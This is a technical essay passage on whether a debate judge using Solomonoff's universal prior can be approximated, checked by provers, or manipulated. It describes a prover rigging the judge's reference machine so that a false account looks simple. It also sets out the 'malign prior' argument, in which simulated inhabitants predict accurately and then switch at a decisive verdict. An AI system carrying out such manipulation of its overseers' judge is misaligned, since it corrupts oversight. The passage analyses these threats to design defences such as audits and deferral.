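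## Can an uncomputable verdict be approximated or checked?

No computer can run the universal judge, so its guarantees matter in practice only if a real judge can approximate its verdicts or confirm them with the provers' help. How far either is possible depends on how uncomputable those verdicts are.

A computer can approach M(x) from below by running every program for longer and longer. If M(x) is above one in a million, the total weight of the programs that have printed x eventually passes one in a million, which proves that M(x) is above it. If M(x) is lower, this method never proves that it is, because a program that has printed nothing yet may still print x.

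The judge's forecasts are harder to pin down, as Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved. A forecast divides one rising total by another, so the estimate can move in either direction. Suppose a computer wants the probability that the verdict is "true". It runs every program for the same number of steps and finds these weights, in millionths, for the transcript followed by each verdict:

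| Steps per program | Weight of "true" | Weight of "false" | Forecast of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 1 million | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 5 | 67% |

The forecast swings even though the weights only grow. Each swing from two thirds to one third, or back, at least doubles the larger weight, and the two weights cannot add up to more than 1. At most 16 more swings of that size can therefore follow the last row. The computer can work out this limit, but not when the next swing will come or whether there will be one.

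Leike and Hutter show that such forecasts are only limit-computable. The estimate settles on the right value, but in general no finite amount of computing can confirm that a forecast is above a given number, or that it isn't. Normalisation does not change this. Another way to deal with programs that stop printing is to remove them from M, but on some universal machines the resulting forecasts are not even limit-computable. Leike and Hutter think an ideal model must at least be limit-computable, since ordinary computers could not otherwise approximate it.

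### Putnam's argument

Putnam published his argument in 1963 to criticize the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg reduces it to a conflict between two demands. A universal method should eventually predict every computable sequence, and it should itself be computable. No method meets both, because Putnam's adversary can run any computable predictor and output the opposite of each bit it predicts.

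It might seem enough for a computer to approach the predictor's probabilities from below, as it can with M. Sterkenburg shows that this fails too. Suppose such a predictor learns every computable sequence. A program can then defeat it:

1. The program considers longer and longer runs of 1s. For each run, it calculates rising estimates of the probability that the predictor gives to another 1.
2. It stops when one of these estimates exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of 1s is a computable sequence and the predictor learns it.
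3. It prints that run of 1s and then a 0.
4. It starts again from there.

The predictor expects a 1 every time the program prints a 0, so it never learns this computable sequence. Allowing limit-computable predictors doesn't remove the difficulty, because Putnam's original construction, given an oracle for the halting problem, defeats any limit-computable predictor meant to learn every limit-computable sequence.

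Sterkenburg also considers approximations. A judge has to stop calculating at some point and give a verdict. If a program can carry out the stopping rule, the judge is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it; otherwise, nobody can follow the rule.

However, a prover with much less computing time than the judge could not use Putnam's strategy, because the adversary has to complete the judge's calculation before each verdict.

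Computable judges can still learn a great deal. Belot shows in *Mechanical Turkeys* that if any computable method can learn to predict every sequence in some class, a computable Bayesian can too. But in general, this Bayesian cannot become highly confident in its predictions, however much data it sees, and its prior cannot include all relevant background knowledge. Such a judge might favour the right verdict every time and still never reach the 95% certainty that a court requires.

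### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and the standard reply is that judges with different machines will come to agree as data accumulate. The prior also can't be computed, and the standard reply to that is that computers can approximate it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that defenders of Solomonoff's method cannot give both replies.

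Judges are guaranteed to reach agreement only if each gives some probability to everything the other considers possible. Universal priors meet this condition. But Putnam's argument implies that every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence, so two computable approximations of a universal prior may rule out different sequences and can then disagree forever.

Neth illustrates this with a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin flip, and so gives probability zero to an endless run of 0s. Suppose a second predictor gives equal weight to the fair coin and to the endless run. After ten 0s, the second gives a probability of 99.9% to all the remaining bits being 0. The first still gives that a probability of zero, and would after a thousand more 0s. Neth also cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one predictor gives zero probability to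 something that another gives positive probability, the other must also give positive probability to their disagreement growing to the maximum as they see the same evidence.

The two approximations might use different universal machines or approximate the same prior in different ways. A designer could accept only approximations that agree on which sequences are possible. But these would all exclude some computable sequence in advance, and the theory was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

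A defender might also say that the judge really holds the ideal prior and uses the approximations only to report its probabilities. Neth doubts that a physical judge can hold an uncomputable prior, because such a judge seems able to represent and act on only a computable one.

The dilemma is serious for a long series of debates but much less so for a single one. If two courts approximate the same universal prior on the same transcript, their forecasts converge as computing time increases, regardless of what each would have ruled out in the long run. Disagreement due to the choice of universal machine fades only as the transcript grows. No computable schedule for adding computing time as the transcript grows can guarantee that both kinds of disagreement disappear.

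### An ideal that nobody can reach

An ideal can be useful even if every approximation of it loses some of its guarantees. Sterkenburg compares the view that Solomonoff's method is a gold standard to work in epistemology on norms that limited reasoners can't meet but can try to approach.

Sterkenburg finds the advice to approximate a universal judge very weak. Any computable judge counts as an approximation to some universal judge, because somebody can design a universal machine on which only that judge emerges within the time limit. Calling a court's procedure an approximation therefore gives no reason to trust it. Sterkenburg thinks that, without an argument for a particular machine, the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

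This criticism does not affect every lesson of the model. Any computer can calculate the correct weight for four heads shown by a selective prover, using Bayes' rule and a short list of hypotheses. But because this calculation does not need a prior over all programs, it lends no special support to one.

One reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue, who writes as gjm, raised a related objection to its comparison with computer chess. Shannon also described a method that looks only a few moves ahead, which a machine of his day could have carried out well enough to beat some beginners. Trying every program up to a useful length would take too long even for a computer made from the whole observable universe. In gjm's view, finding a method that needs infinite computing power is a smaller advance than Shannon's.

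Another reader answered that the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue people use to identify a sequence from its first few terms, works as a useful abridged version of Solomonoff's method. But people chose its entries because they found them interesting, so much of its success comes from a human prior.

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* calls for a more practical replacement, a prior that favours simple hypotheses but supports exact Bayesian planning in time polynomial in the description length. Proofs about alignment could then apply to real systems instead of to "theoretical proxies such as Solomonoff inductors".

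### Programs that provers can show

A judge that cannot search through all programs can leave the search to the provers. One prover presents a program that prints the transcript followed by "true", and says how many steps it takes. The rival does the same for "false". The judge runs each program for the stated number of steps, so neither prover can fake what its program prints. If the first prover's program is 500 bits long and the rival's is 480, those two programs alone favour "false" by 2²⁰, or about a million to 1.

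A prover cannot in general prove that no shorter program exists, as Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s. Suppose a formal system proves only true statements, and a program of 10,000 bits can search through all its proofs. That program can be extended to find the first proof that some particular string has a description length above 20,000 bits, and to print that string. Writing the number 20,000 takes 15 bits, so the extended program has about 10,015. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that no program that short can print. The system therefore contains no such proof for any string, even though nearly all strings of 30,000 bits have description lengths above 20,000.

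If a debater claims that no shorter program exists, a rival can refute the claim by producing one. If the rival produces none, the judge learns only that the rival's search failed. How much that failure counts as evidence depends on the rival's skill, just as the irrelevant reply in feature debate counted only if the opponent was unlikely to overlook a winning argument.

### A game with two moves

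Provers can also debate the universal judge's verdict directly through the following game, which is based on the definition of limit-computability. A stage is the number of steps each program is allowed to run, as in the table of swinging forecasts.

1. One side says that the universal judge favours "true" and names a stage after which, it says, the estimate stays above one half.
2. The other side names any later stage.
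3. The judge computes the estimate at that later stage. If it is above one half, the first side wins, and otherwise the second side wins.

If the universal judge's forecast is above one half, the estimates eventually stay above one half, so the first side can win by naming a late enough stage. If the forecast is below one half, they eventually stay below it, so the second side can always find a stage that wins. In the example, a side that names 1,000 steps loses to a rival that names a million. The game fails only when the forecast is exactly one half, because the estimates may then approach one half from either side or keep crossing it.

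No computable formula can give an upper limit on how late the winning stage might be. If there were one, a program could calculate the estimate at that stage, find which bit the universal judge favours, and print the opposite bit every time. Solomonoff's bound rules out such a computable sequence. The stage can be so late because a short program may run for a very long time. For example, a program of a few hundred bits can count to 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ before it prints anything.

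The provers can do much of the calculation. If they disagree about the estimate at the later stage, they can repeatedly split the calculation in half, as in the debate about primes. A calculation of 10³⁰ steps needs about 100 halvings. Some protocols also use opaque pointers, which are labels for objects too large for the judge to read. Irving points out that with pointers, the judge's work can stay polynomial in the length of the question, however much work the provers do. He adds that a malicious prover cannot make an honest one do much more work than an honest debate would need. He also says that some schemes with pointers reach every decidable problem, meaning every problem a program can always answer in finite time.

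A program can compute the estimate at a named stage but not the universal judge's verdict, which creates two difficulties for the honest side. The opponent can name an extremely late stage, and the honest side must then be able to compute the estimate there. The honest side must also choose its own stage well, which no program can do reliably. If both sides are computers, the first side only has to name a stage after which its rival can't find a reversal. The game then shows which verdict survives the rival's search, but a longer search might overturn it.

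### Allied provers in separate rooms

Even provers who are on the same side can be informative if the judge questions them separately. *MIP\* = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a large network. Two allied provers claim that its points can be split into two groups, with at least 90% of the links running between the groups. The judge picks a random link, sends each prover a randomly chosen end of it, and asks which group that point is in. The provers' answers must match if they receive the same point and differ if they receive opposite ends.

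Honest provers pass at least 95% of the time. If every division of the network puts at most 60% of the links between groups, any two provers can pass at most 90% of the time, because neither knows which point the other received. The judge examines only one link, however large the network is.

Ji and colleagues proved that provers who cannot communicate but share entangled quantum particles can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in RE, the class of claims that a program could confirm in a finite time if they were true. Measurements of the entangled particles can be correlated in ways that no prior agreement between the provers could produce. The judge sets a game that the provers can win with certainty if the claim is true, and at most half the time if it is false. If the judge plays ten such games in turn, the provers win all ten for a false claim at most about once in a thousand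 attempts.

The proof starts with a game that the provers can win if a given program halts within n steps. Ji and colleagues showed how to compress such games, so that a judge doing the same amount of work can check whether the program halts within 2ⁿ steps. Applying the compression to its own result removes the limit on the number of steps. This reduces the judge's work but requires the provers to use larger and larger entangled states. No such protocol can go beyond RE, because a computer can search through the provers' possible strategies and will eventually find a good one if it exists.

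The claim that M(x) exceeds q is in RE, because the rising estimates of M(x) eventually exceed q if the claim is true. Allied provers could therefore convince a fast judge of it, even if the programs that print x take 10¹⁰⁰ steps to do so. The judge's work would depend only on the lengths of x and q. But a forecast compares two weights, and a single alliance that can prove only lower bounds cannot show which weight is larger.

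A fast judge could check the universal judge's verdict by hearing from two rival alliances, unless the two weights are equal. The alliance for "true" names a number q and proves that the transcript followed by "true" has a weight above q. The alliance for "false" must then prove that the transcript followed by "false" also has a weight above q. Suppose the weights are 12 millionths for "true" and 5 millionths for "false". The first alliance can name 8 millionths, which the second cannot match. If the weight for "false" is 30 millionths instead, the second alliance can match every number that the first can prove. This result follows from the theorem and the definition of M, but an honest alliance for "true" still has to find a number that its rivals cannot reach, and no program can find one in every case.

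A later theorem, in *MIP^co = coRE* (Lin, 2025), covers the opposite kind of claim, one that a program could refute in a finite time if it were false. Examples are "M(x) is at most q" and "no program shorter than 480 bits prints x". The theorem uses a broader model of entanglement, in which the provers measure one shared system and the order of their measurements makes no difference. Such provers can convince a fast judge of these claims, so they could establish beyond reasonable doubt statements that, by Chaitin's theorem, ordinary methods cannot prove.

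A judge cannot rely on both theorems, because at most one of the two models describes the entanglement available to the provers. If provers can share the broader kind of entanglement, they may be able to cheat in the games that Ji and colleagues designed. If they cannot, honest provers may be unable to win Lin's games. One known game could in principle show which model is right, because provers can win it with certainty in the broader model but less than half the time in the narrower one. Lin notes that the game is impractical as an experiment because its question and answer sets have around 10²⁰ members.

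### Priors that charge for running time

A designer can also replace the universal prior with a computable one. In 1973 Levin proposed scoring a program by its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Jürgen Schmidhuber used this idea in 2002 to construct the speed prior. In a simple version, a program of n bits that takes t steps to print x has the weight 2⁻ⁿ / t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit to the program does.

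As gjm observes, the error can be bounded if programs get less weight the longer they run. After every program has run for N steps, those that have not yet printed x can have a combined weight of at most 1/N. The judge can therefore check whether its estimate is good enough, but getting a good enough estimate may take impossibly long. A transcript of 1,000 random-looking bits has a total weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less, so N would have to exceed 2¹⁰⁰⁰ before the error bound was smaller than the weight being estimated.

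The argument for dominance still works, with an added charge for time. If a program for the world and the provers needs at most t(n) steps to produce n bits, then, up to a constant,

extra log-loss after n bits ≤ K(μ) + log₂ t(n)

Suppose K(μ) is 500 bits and t(n) is n². After a million bits, the penalty for running time is about 40 bits, which raises the limit on total expected squared error from 173 to 187. Because this limit keeps growing slowly with the transcript, it still implies that large errors become rare, but no longer that they eventually stop. If the running time doubles with every bit, the penalty after n bits is n bits, and the guarantee is no better than that of a judge who always says 50%.

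The defender of Solomonoff's method in Yudkowsky's dialogue dislikes a related method of Levin's because it "assigns probability zero to quantum mechanics". Ordinary computers may need roughly 2³⁰⁰ steps to simulate 300 entangled particles. In the simple version of Levin's method described here, the penalty for that is about 300 bits, which leaves the probability above zero. Repeating the experiment a thousand times adds only about 10 bits, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the total time.

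Stronger provers are a more serious problem for debate. Putnam's adversary has to run the judge before choosing each bit, so it takes at least as long as the judge. Because the prior penalizes computation time, the guarantee is worthless against this adversary. A judge with this prior has useful guarantees only against provers that compute less than it does, but people want to use debate when the provers compute more.

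The provers' computing power can help if the judge uses a simpler prior, which ignores every program that takes more than T steps to print the whole transcript. The K(μ) limit on extra log-loss still holds for every μ that a program can simulate within T steps. Finding the total weight is now a counting problem like the one about primes. A prover states the totals for programs that begin with 0 and for those that begin with 1, the rival picks the total it thinks is wrong, and they repeat this for each next bit until they disagree about a single program. If T is 10,000, the judge follows at most 10,000 rounds and runs one program, instead of trying up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the rival must be able to tell which total is wrong. If neither prover can compute the sum, a false total may survive, as an obfuscated argument can.

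## How far the verdict depends on the prior

Even if provers could compute the universal judge's verdict exactly, a second judge with a different universal machine could read the same transcript and reach the opposite verdict, because a different programming language makes different hypotheses short. The invariance theorem limits this disagreement. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found it independently in the 1960s, and it is the usual answer to the charge that the universal prior is arbitrary.

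### The invariance theorem

Call the two machines U and V. Because U is universal, some program makes it behave exactly like V. That program is a translator between the two languages. If it is c bits long, then for every hypothesis h and every transcript x

K on U of h ≤ K on V of h + c

M on U of x ≥ 2^(−c) × M on V of x

The first line holds because putting the translator in front of a description in V's language gives a description for U. The second follows in the same way as dominance: with probability 2^(−c), the first c coin flips spell out the translator, and U then treats the later flips as V would. A second translator, possibly of a different length, gives the same bounds with U and V swapped. Changing the machine therefore changes each weight by at most a constant factor, which depends on the two machines but not on the hypothesis or the transcript.

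The choice of machine can change a hypothesis's weight by an enormous factor. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) uses the example of the Game of Life, a simple set of rules for switching the cells of a grid on and off. Programmers have written it in as few as 6 bytes in one language and 96 in another. If these are the shortest programs in their languages, the hypothesis has 2^720 times as much weight on a machine that runs the first language as on one that runs the second.

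The choice between U and V can decide a debate even when the translators between them are short. Suppose the translators are 100 bits long in both directions, which is about 12 characters of text. Switching machines can then raise or lower a hypothesis's prior weight by a factor of up to 2^100. Suppose also that V gives a true and a false account of the case equal weight, while U makes the true one 100 bits longer. The provers present forty independent items of evidence, each favouring the truth by 4 to 1. Each item is worth 2 bits, so together they supply 80 bits, which is enough for a judge using V to favour the true account but not for a judge using U.

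The judge with V ends at 2^80 to 1 for the truth. The judge with U is still at 2^20 to 1 against it (about a million to 1) and would need ten more items to reach even odds. If U also made the false account 100 bits shorter, the judge would need sixty more items instead of ten. Evidence in real debates may also be much weaker than 4 to 1. Four heads from the selective coin prover gave 0.27 bits of evidence, so offsetting 100 bits would take about 370 such displays.

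Defenders reply that different universal priors merge with enough data, and their forecasts do converge with probability 1 if a computable process generates the transcript. The invariance theorem also guarantees that the total log-loss of the judge with U never exceeds the other judge's by more than 100 bits. Over 10,000 debates with recorded verdicts, that averages at most a hundredth of a bit per debate. But all of the excess loss can occur in one debate. In the example, the judge with U loses about 80 bits on evidence it did not expect and another 20 on the verdict, and the debate ends before it has recovered.

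Sterkenburg points out that it matters whether someone chooses the machines or the transcript first. For two fixed machines, the description lengths per bit of transcript converge as the transcript grows. But for a transcript fixed in advance, someone can pick two machines whose description lengths differ by as much as they like. For any two universal predictors, the forecasts also never converge on some sequences, although a computable process has probability zero of producing such a sequence.

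Shared reading before a debate can help. If both judges have read a library that contains a manual for V's language, a program on U can refer to the manual instead of carrying its own translator. The program still needs about 40 bits to specify the manual's location in a library of a trillion bits.

Reading more of the transcript doesn't settle claims that the transcript leaves open. In the example of the coin whose tails the prover may be hiding, two explanations predict exactly the same transcripts. If U makes "every flip shown" 3 bits shorter and V makes "tails hidden" 3 bits shorter, the judge using U stays at 8 to 1 for the claim and the judge using V stays at 8 to 1 against it. The two judges can make identical forecasts of what the prover will show and still never resolve this disagreement.

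### Bad universal priors

A judge that also acts can do worse. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that a suitable machine can make AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-seeking agent, follow almost any fixed policy.

The "dogmatic" prior gives a large weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent obeys a given policy, but gives no reward after the first disobedient act. As long as the agent obeys, this world predicts exactly what the ordinary universal mixture predicts, so no observation lowers its weight. Suppose it starts with 1,000 times the weight of the mixture, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent then expects less than 0.001 from disobeying, so it will obey whenever it expects more than that from obeying.

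A policy that predicts every third bit correctly earns an average reward of 1/3. With the wrong prior, AIXI would keep following this policy, although random guessing would earn 1/2. The machine that defines the wrong prior needn't look strange, since it can run any program for the good machine with only about 10 extra bits. Translating its programs for the good machine takes more bits, because that translator has to include a description of the policy.

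Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference" prior for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The prior's machine scrambles the agent's actions with m random bits, so every policy looks equally good. They call this machine unnatural because it has no program of m bits or fewer, and they note a similar problem for pure prediction. If the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, Solomonoff's method is not guaranteed to make fewer than m errors in the first m predictions.

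The invariance theorem limits how much a bad prior can mislead a judge that only predicts. A judge that decides which claims to audit has no such protection, because a bad prior can keep it from ever ordering the audit that would correct it. Random audits avoid this problem if the designer runs the random selection and the judge cannot influence it. A participant in the discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* similarly proposes that an operator override an agent's choices during a long learning phase. If the prior is bad enough, that phase would have to be extremely long.

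### The dispute over Occam's razor

One defence of a universal prior is that it favours simple hypotheses and that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) reconstructs an argument for the second claim. Universal predictors prefer continuations that make the data easier to compress, and Solomonoff proved that these predictors converge on the truth in essentially every case. A preference for simplicity therefore leads to the truth.

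The difficulty is that "essentially every case" means every case in which an effective process generates the data. A process is effective if a program can approach its probabilities from below, as it can with M. Sterkenburg shows what this implies using a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter. By this theorem, the predictors that coin flips produce on all universal machines are exactly the Bayesian mixtures that have effective weights and give some weight to every effective process.

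Read this way, the first premise says that the predictors assume an effective process, and the second says that they succeed if there is one. Any Bayesian has a guarantee of that kind. If the truth starts with weight w, the total expected extra log-loss is at most

−log₂ w

whatever the reason for the weight. Consider a judge that puts half its weight on one elaborate conspiracy theory of 10,000 bits and divides the rest by description length. For every other hypothesis, its guarantee is only 1 bit weaker than the ordinary universal judge's. The preference for short programs affects how quickly the judge learns a particular truth, but it isn't what makes the judge converge.

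A defender can correctly answer that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. The weights cannot add up to more than 1, so at most a million hypotheses can each have a weight of at least one in a million. Nearly all long programs must therefore have tiny weights under any prior. But this does little to settle a debate between two particular accounts, because a suitable choice of machine can make either one short.

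Sterkenburg concludes that the theory's real assumption is computability, which he finds more natural as a limit on people's prediction methods than on the world.

Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on the choice of machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice. In later work he accepted the choice as an unavoidable and subjective way of putting in prior information. Carnap, whose inductive logic had inspired Solomonoff, made a similar change. He first proposed a single measure of confirmation and later a continuous range of them, from which the user has to choose.

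### Who should choose the machine

If choosing a machine amounts to choosing the weights, an interested party should not make the choice alone. Suppose a prover may propose a new machine, and its favourite false account takes 500 bits on the old one. The new machine runs that account when a program begins with 0, and passes the remaining bits to the old machine when a program begins with 1. The new machine is still universal, and every old program still works with 1 extra bit. But the false account now takes 1 bit instead of 500. If the true account took 480 bits before, it now takes 481, and the judge starts at 2^480 to 1 against it. Bringing the odds back to even would take 240 independent items of evidence, each favouring the true account by 4 to 1.

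A designer who checked only that the new machine could run old programs would find a 1-bit translator and might see no danger. The translator in the other direction must contain the 500-bit account, so checking its length would reveal the trick. If both translators were limited to 10 bits, no change of machine could shift the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of more than 2^20, or about a million. Leike and Hutter consider requirements of this kind and object that they only move the choice to the reference machine.

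Markus Müller tried in 2010 to do without a reference machine. He considered a process that moves randomly from one universal machine to another, with a move more likely when the translator between the two machines is shorter. If the share of time spent on each machine settled to a fixed value, those shares would give a natural weighting of the machines. Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists, and concluded that "there is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence".

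Rival provers could partly replace an objective choice of machine. If each prover proposes a machine with its preferred account built in, and the judge gives each machine half the weight, each account starts with at least a quarter of the total. Forty items of evidence that each favour the true account by 4 to 1 then favour it by about 2^80 to 1 overall.

This works only if the provers choose the machine before they know what the transcript will contain. Otherwise, a prover can build into the machine an account that predicts the transcript word for word, while an honest account would leave many details to chance. If those details amount to 1,000 bits, the tailor-made account gains a factor of 2^1000 over the honest one. A designer should therefore fix the machine before the provers investigate the case, as a legal system fixes its rules of evidence before a dispute arises.

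The designer can also state how much a verdict depends on the choice of machine. If the two translators have lengths c and c′ in bits, changing the machine shifts the base-2 logarithm of the odds by at most c + c′. Odds of 2^60 to 1 therefore cannot reverse if each translator is shorter than 30 bits. At odds of 100 to 1, this bound rules out a reversal only if the translators total less than about 6.6 bits.

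### Hypotheses with inhabitants

The provers may not be the only parties with an interest in the judge's prior. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign", because some of its hypotheses describe worlds whose inhabitants would want to influence anyone who uses it. Xu sets out the argument in detail. Its main steps are these:

1. The universal prior takes no account of running time, so a short program can simulate a whole world for an immense period.
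2. In some simple worlds, intelligent beings evolve and gain control of much of their surroundings.
3. Some of them realise that reasoners elsewhere use the universal prior, and that a short program could read out a particular part of their world as a prediction.
4. They use that part to predict the data of somebody who will base an important decision on the prior. Because the predictions are accurate, the program that describes their world keeps its weight.
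5. When the decision comes, they make whatever prediction serves their aims.

In a debate, the inhabitants would predict the transcript correctly up to the verdict. They would have no reason to influence the verdict in a dispute over a parking fine, but they might if the verdict determined which program people would run next, since they could profit from a program that shared their aims.

Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could specify a suitable version of the Game of Life, with a starting pattern and a place to read the output, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. A program that describes the judge's actual world must also pick out the judge's data from everything else in it, which may take many bits. Inhabitants of the Game of Life could save some of those bits by concentrating on important decisions and on universal machines that give their own world a short description. Xu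 suggests that the choice of machine could gain them a factor of a million to a billion, and the choice of decisions another factor of a thousand. Together these factors are worth 30 to 40 bits, which would put a hypothesis that was 20 bits behind the truth 10 to 20 bits ahead.

Dominance guarantees some weight for every program that simulates a world, however long the program takes to run. But no one has proved that intelligent beings would evolve from a starting pattern of 8 bytes, that they would care about other worlds, or that they could find the right place to write their predictions. The argument depends on whether their program would be shorter than an honest one of equal accuracy, which nobody has calculated.

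The theorems also limit how often such inhabitants could succeed. Suppose their hypotheses start with 2^40 times the weight of the truth, and the truth predicts every right answer with certainty. If the judge considers only the truth and these hypotheses, its total extra log-loss is at most about 40 bits. If somebody records the right answers, the judge can therefore give the right answer a probability of half or less at most about 40 times. This bound is of little use if one wrong verdict would be a catastrophe, and it doesn't apply if nobody ever records the right answers.

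One objection is that a program that predicts accurately for a long time and then switches would need an instruction to switch, making it longer than a program without one. Xu replies that the program needs no such instruction, because the switch follows from the inhabitants' aims. Another objection is that inhabitants of different worlds might want opposite verdicts and so cancel each other out. But since weight falls exponentially with program length, one simple world might outweigh all the other worlds whose inhabitants care about the case.

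Another objection is that the inhabitants live in a computable world and so cannot calculate the universal prior. In the discussion of *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), one participant says that the argument needs a gap between the power to use a prior and the power to understand it well enough to control it. Another replies that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ greatly in efficiency. To influence a universal judge, the inhabitants would not need its exact probabilities, but they would need good forecasts of the transcript and a rough idea of which programs have the most weight. Nobody has shown that they could obtain either.

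### Is the malign hypothesis simply a correct belief?

If the judge has good reason to think it may be inside a simulation, it seems wrong to call that thought an attack. Wyeth originally rejected the malign-prior argument on these grounds. On this view, the universal prior weighs the evidence properly, so people should give the possibility of simulators as much weight as the prior does.

This objection fits one version of the argument well. Suppose a civilisation runs a trillion copies of our world, and each copy is as easy to describe as the original. The copies together outweigh the original by a trillion to 1, and somebody who knew about them might reasonably expect to be living in one.

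Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, gives up part of the objection. A person who reasons about the universe knows that the reasoning happens somewhere inside it, in a brain or a computer. Solomonoff's method does not include this knowledge. Its data could come from anywhere, even the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so an honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a reasoner's sensors. A hypothesis about simulators who care only about decision-makers avoids most of those extra bits. The simulators' advantage would then come from a defect in the prior, and people who do not share the defect need not accept the conclusion.

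Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work. It requires a simple world where intelligent life evolves fairly soon, because specifying a very late time may take many bits. The inhabitants must want to influence other worlds, have enough computing power to simulate them, and perhaps coordinate with other simulators. Our own universe must also be computable. The simulators would naturally intervene at moments that are easy to describe, but such moments become rarer as time passes, so a judge that sees no interventions gradually learns to discount them. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

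A designer can't easily settle the matter by asking for the verdict on the assumption that nobody is simulating the judge, because that requires finding the claim inside the judge's hypotheses, which are programs. None of them is labelled as a simulation. A program may describe only the cells of a grid, and the designer would have to recognise the simulated court in that description.

Other remedies change the prior. If it penalized each program by the logarithm of its running time, a world that ran for 10^40 steps before its inhabitants could make useful predictions would lose about 133 bits. But a program that simply simulated our own universe would also be extremely slow, so the penalty might be just as large for the true hypothesis. Xu also discusses choosing the universal machine at random, for example from precise details of history. Simulators who could not predict the choice would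 lose the advantage of aiming at a particular machine, which accounted for 20 to 30 of their 30 to 40 bits. Making the random choice late would also stop provers from preparing for a known machine, but it would not ensure that the machine was a good one.

### Deferring when the leading hypotheses disagree

A judge could instead keep the suspicious hypotheses and refuse to act on them alone. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an imitator that learns to act as a human demonstrator would and can ask the demonstrator to take over. It weights possible models of the demonstrator by Bayes' rule and ranks them from most to least probable. It includes each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any included model gives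 it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that it asks the demonstrator to take over.

The same rule could work for a judge, with an auditor in place of the demonstrator. Suppose three hypotheses qualify:

| | Probability of "true" | Probability of "false" |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 95% | 5% |
| Second hypothesis | 90% | 10% |
| Third hypothesis | 20% | 80% |
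| What the judge does | answers "true" 20% of the time | answers "false" 5% of the time |

In the remaining 75% of cases, the judge asks for an audit. If the third hypothesis had given "true" 93%, the judge would have answered "true" 90% of the time and asked for an audit only 5% of the time.

Under this rule, if the true hypothesis qualifies and assigns a claim zero probability, the lowest probability of "true" is zero, and the judge cannot answer "true" without an audit. Malign hypotheses that made perfect predictions until the decisive verdict would then cause an audit instead of an error, even if they had far more weight than the true hypothesis.

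Cohen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for their imitator. If an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge, they can put an upper bound on its probability when the imitator acts. They also show that the imitator asks for help less and less often. The proof requires the demonstrator's true policy to be among the imitator's models. In their toy example, an imitator with 531,441 models recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. A client wanted a recommendation on about 12,300 of the 32,768 steps, and the imitator asked for help about 490 times. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

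α must be small enough for the true hypothesis to be included. Cohen and colleagues advise setting it a few orders of magnitude below the true model's starting weight, which designers have to estimate. The earlier bound explains this advice for a universal judge, because it gives the true hypothesis's share at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its starting value. If the true hypothesis takes 500 bits, an α of about 2^(−507) therefore keeps that hypothesis included with a probability of about 99%.

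With so low a threshold, the judge must also consider a vast number of false hypotheses, and at first it might ask for an audit of almost every claim. Switching to a machine that needs a 100-bit translator could also divide the true hypothesis's weight by 2^100, and α would have to fall by the same factor. Cohen and colleagues can make their imitator computable by allowing only models that run in linear time, but their proof then doesn't cover a demonstrator whose behaviour takes longer to compute.

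The judge also needs an auditor who can settle the claim. If there is none, as with the thirty-year effects of a new drug, the judge has to withhold its verdict, which may be all that an adversarial prover wants.
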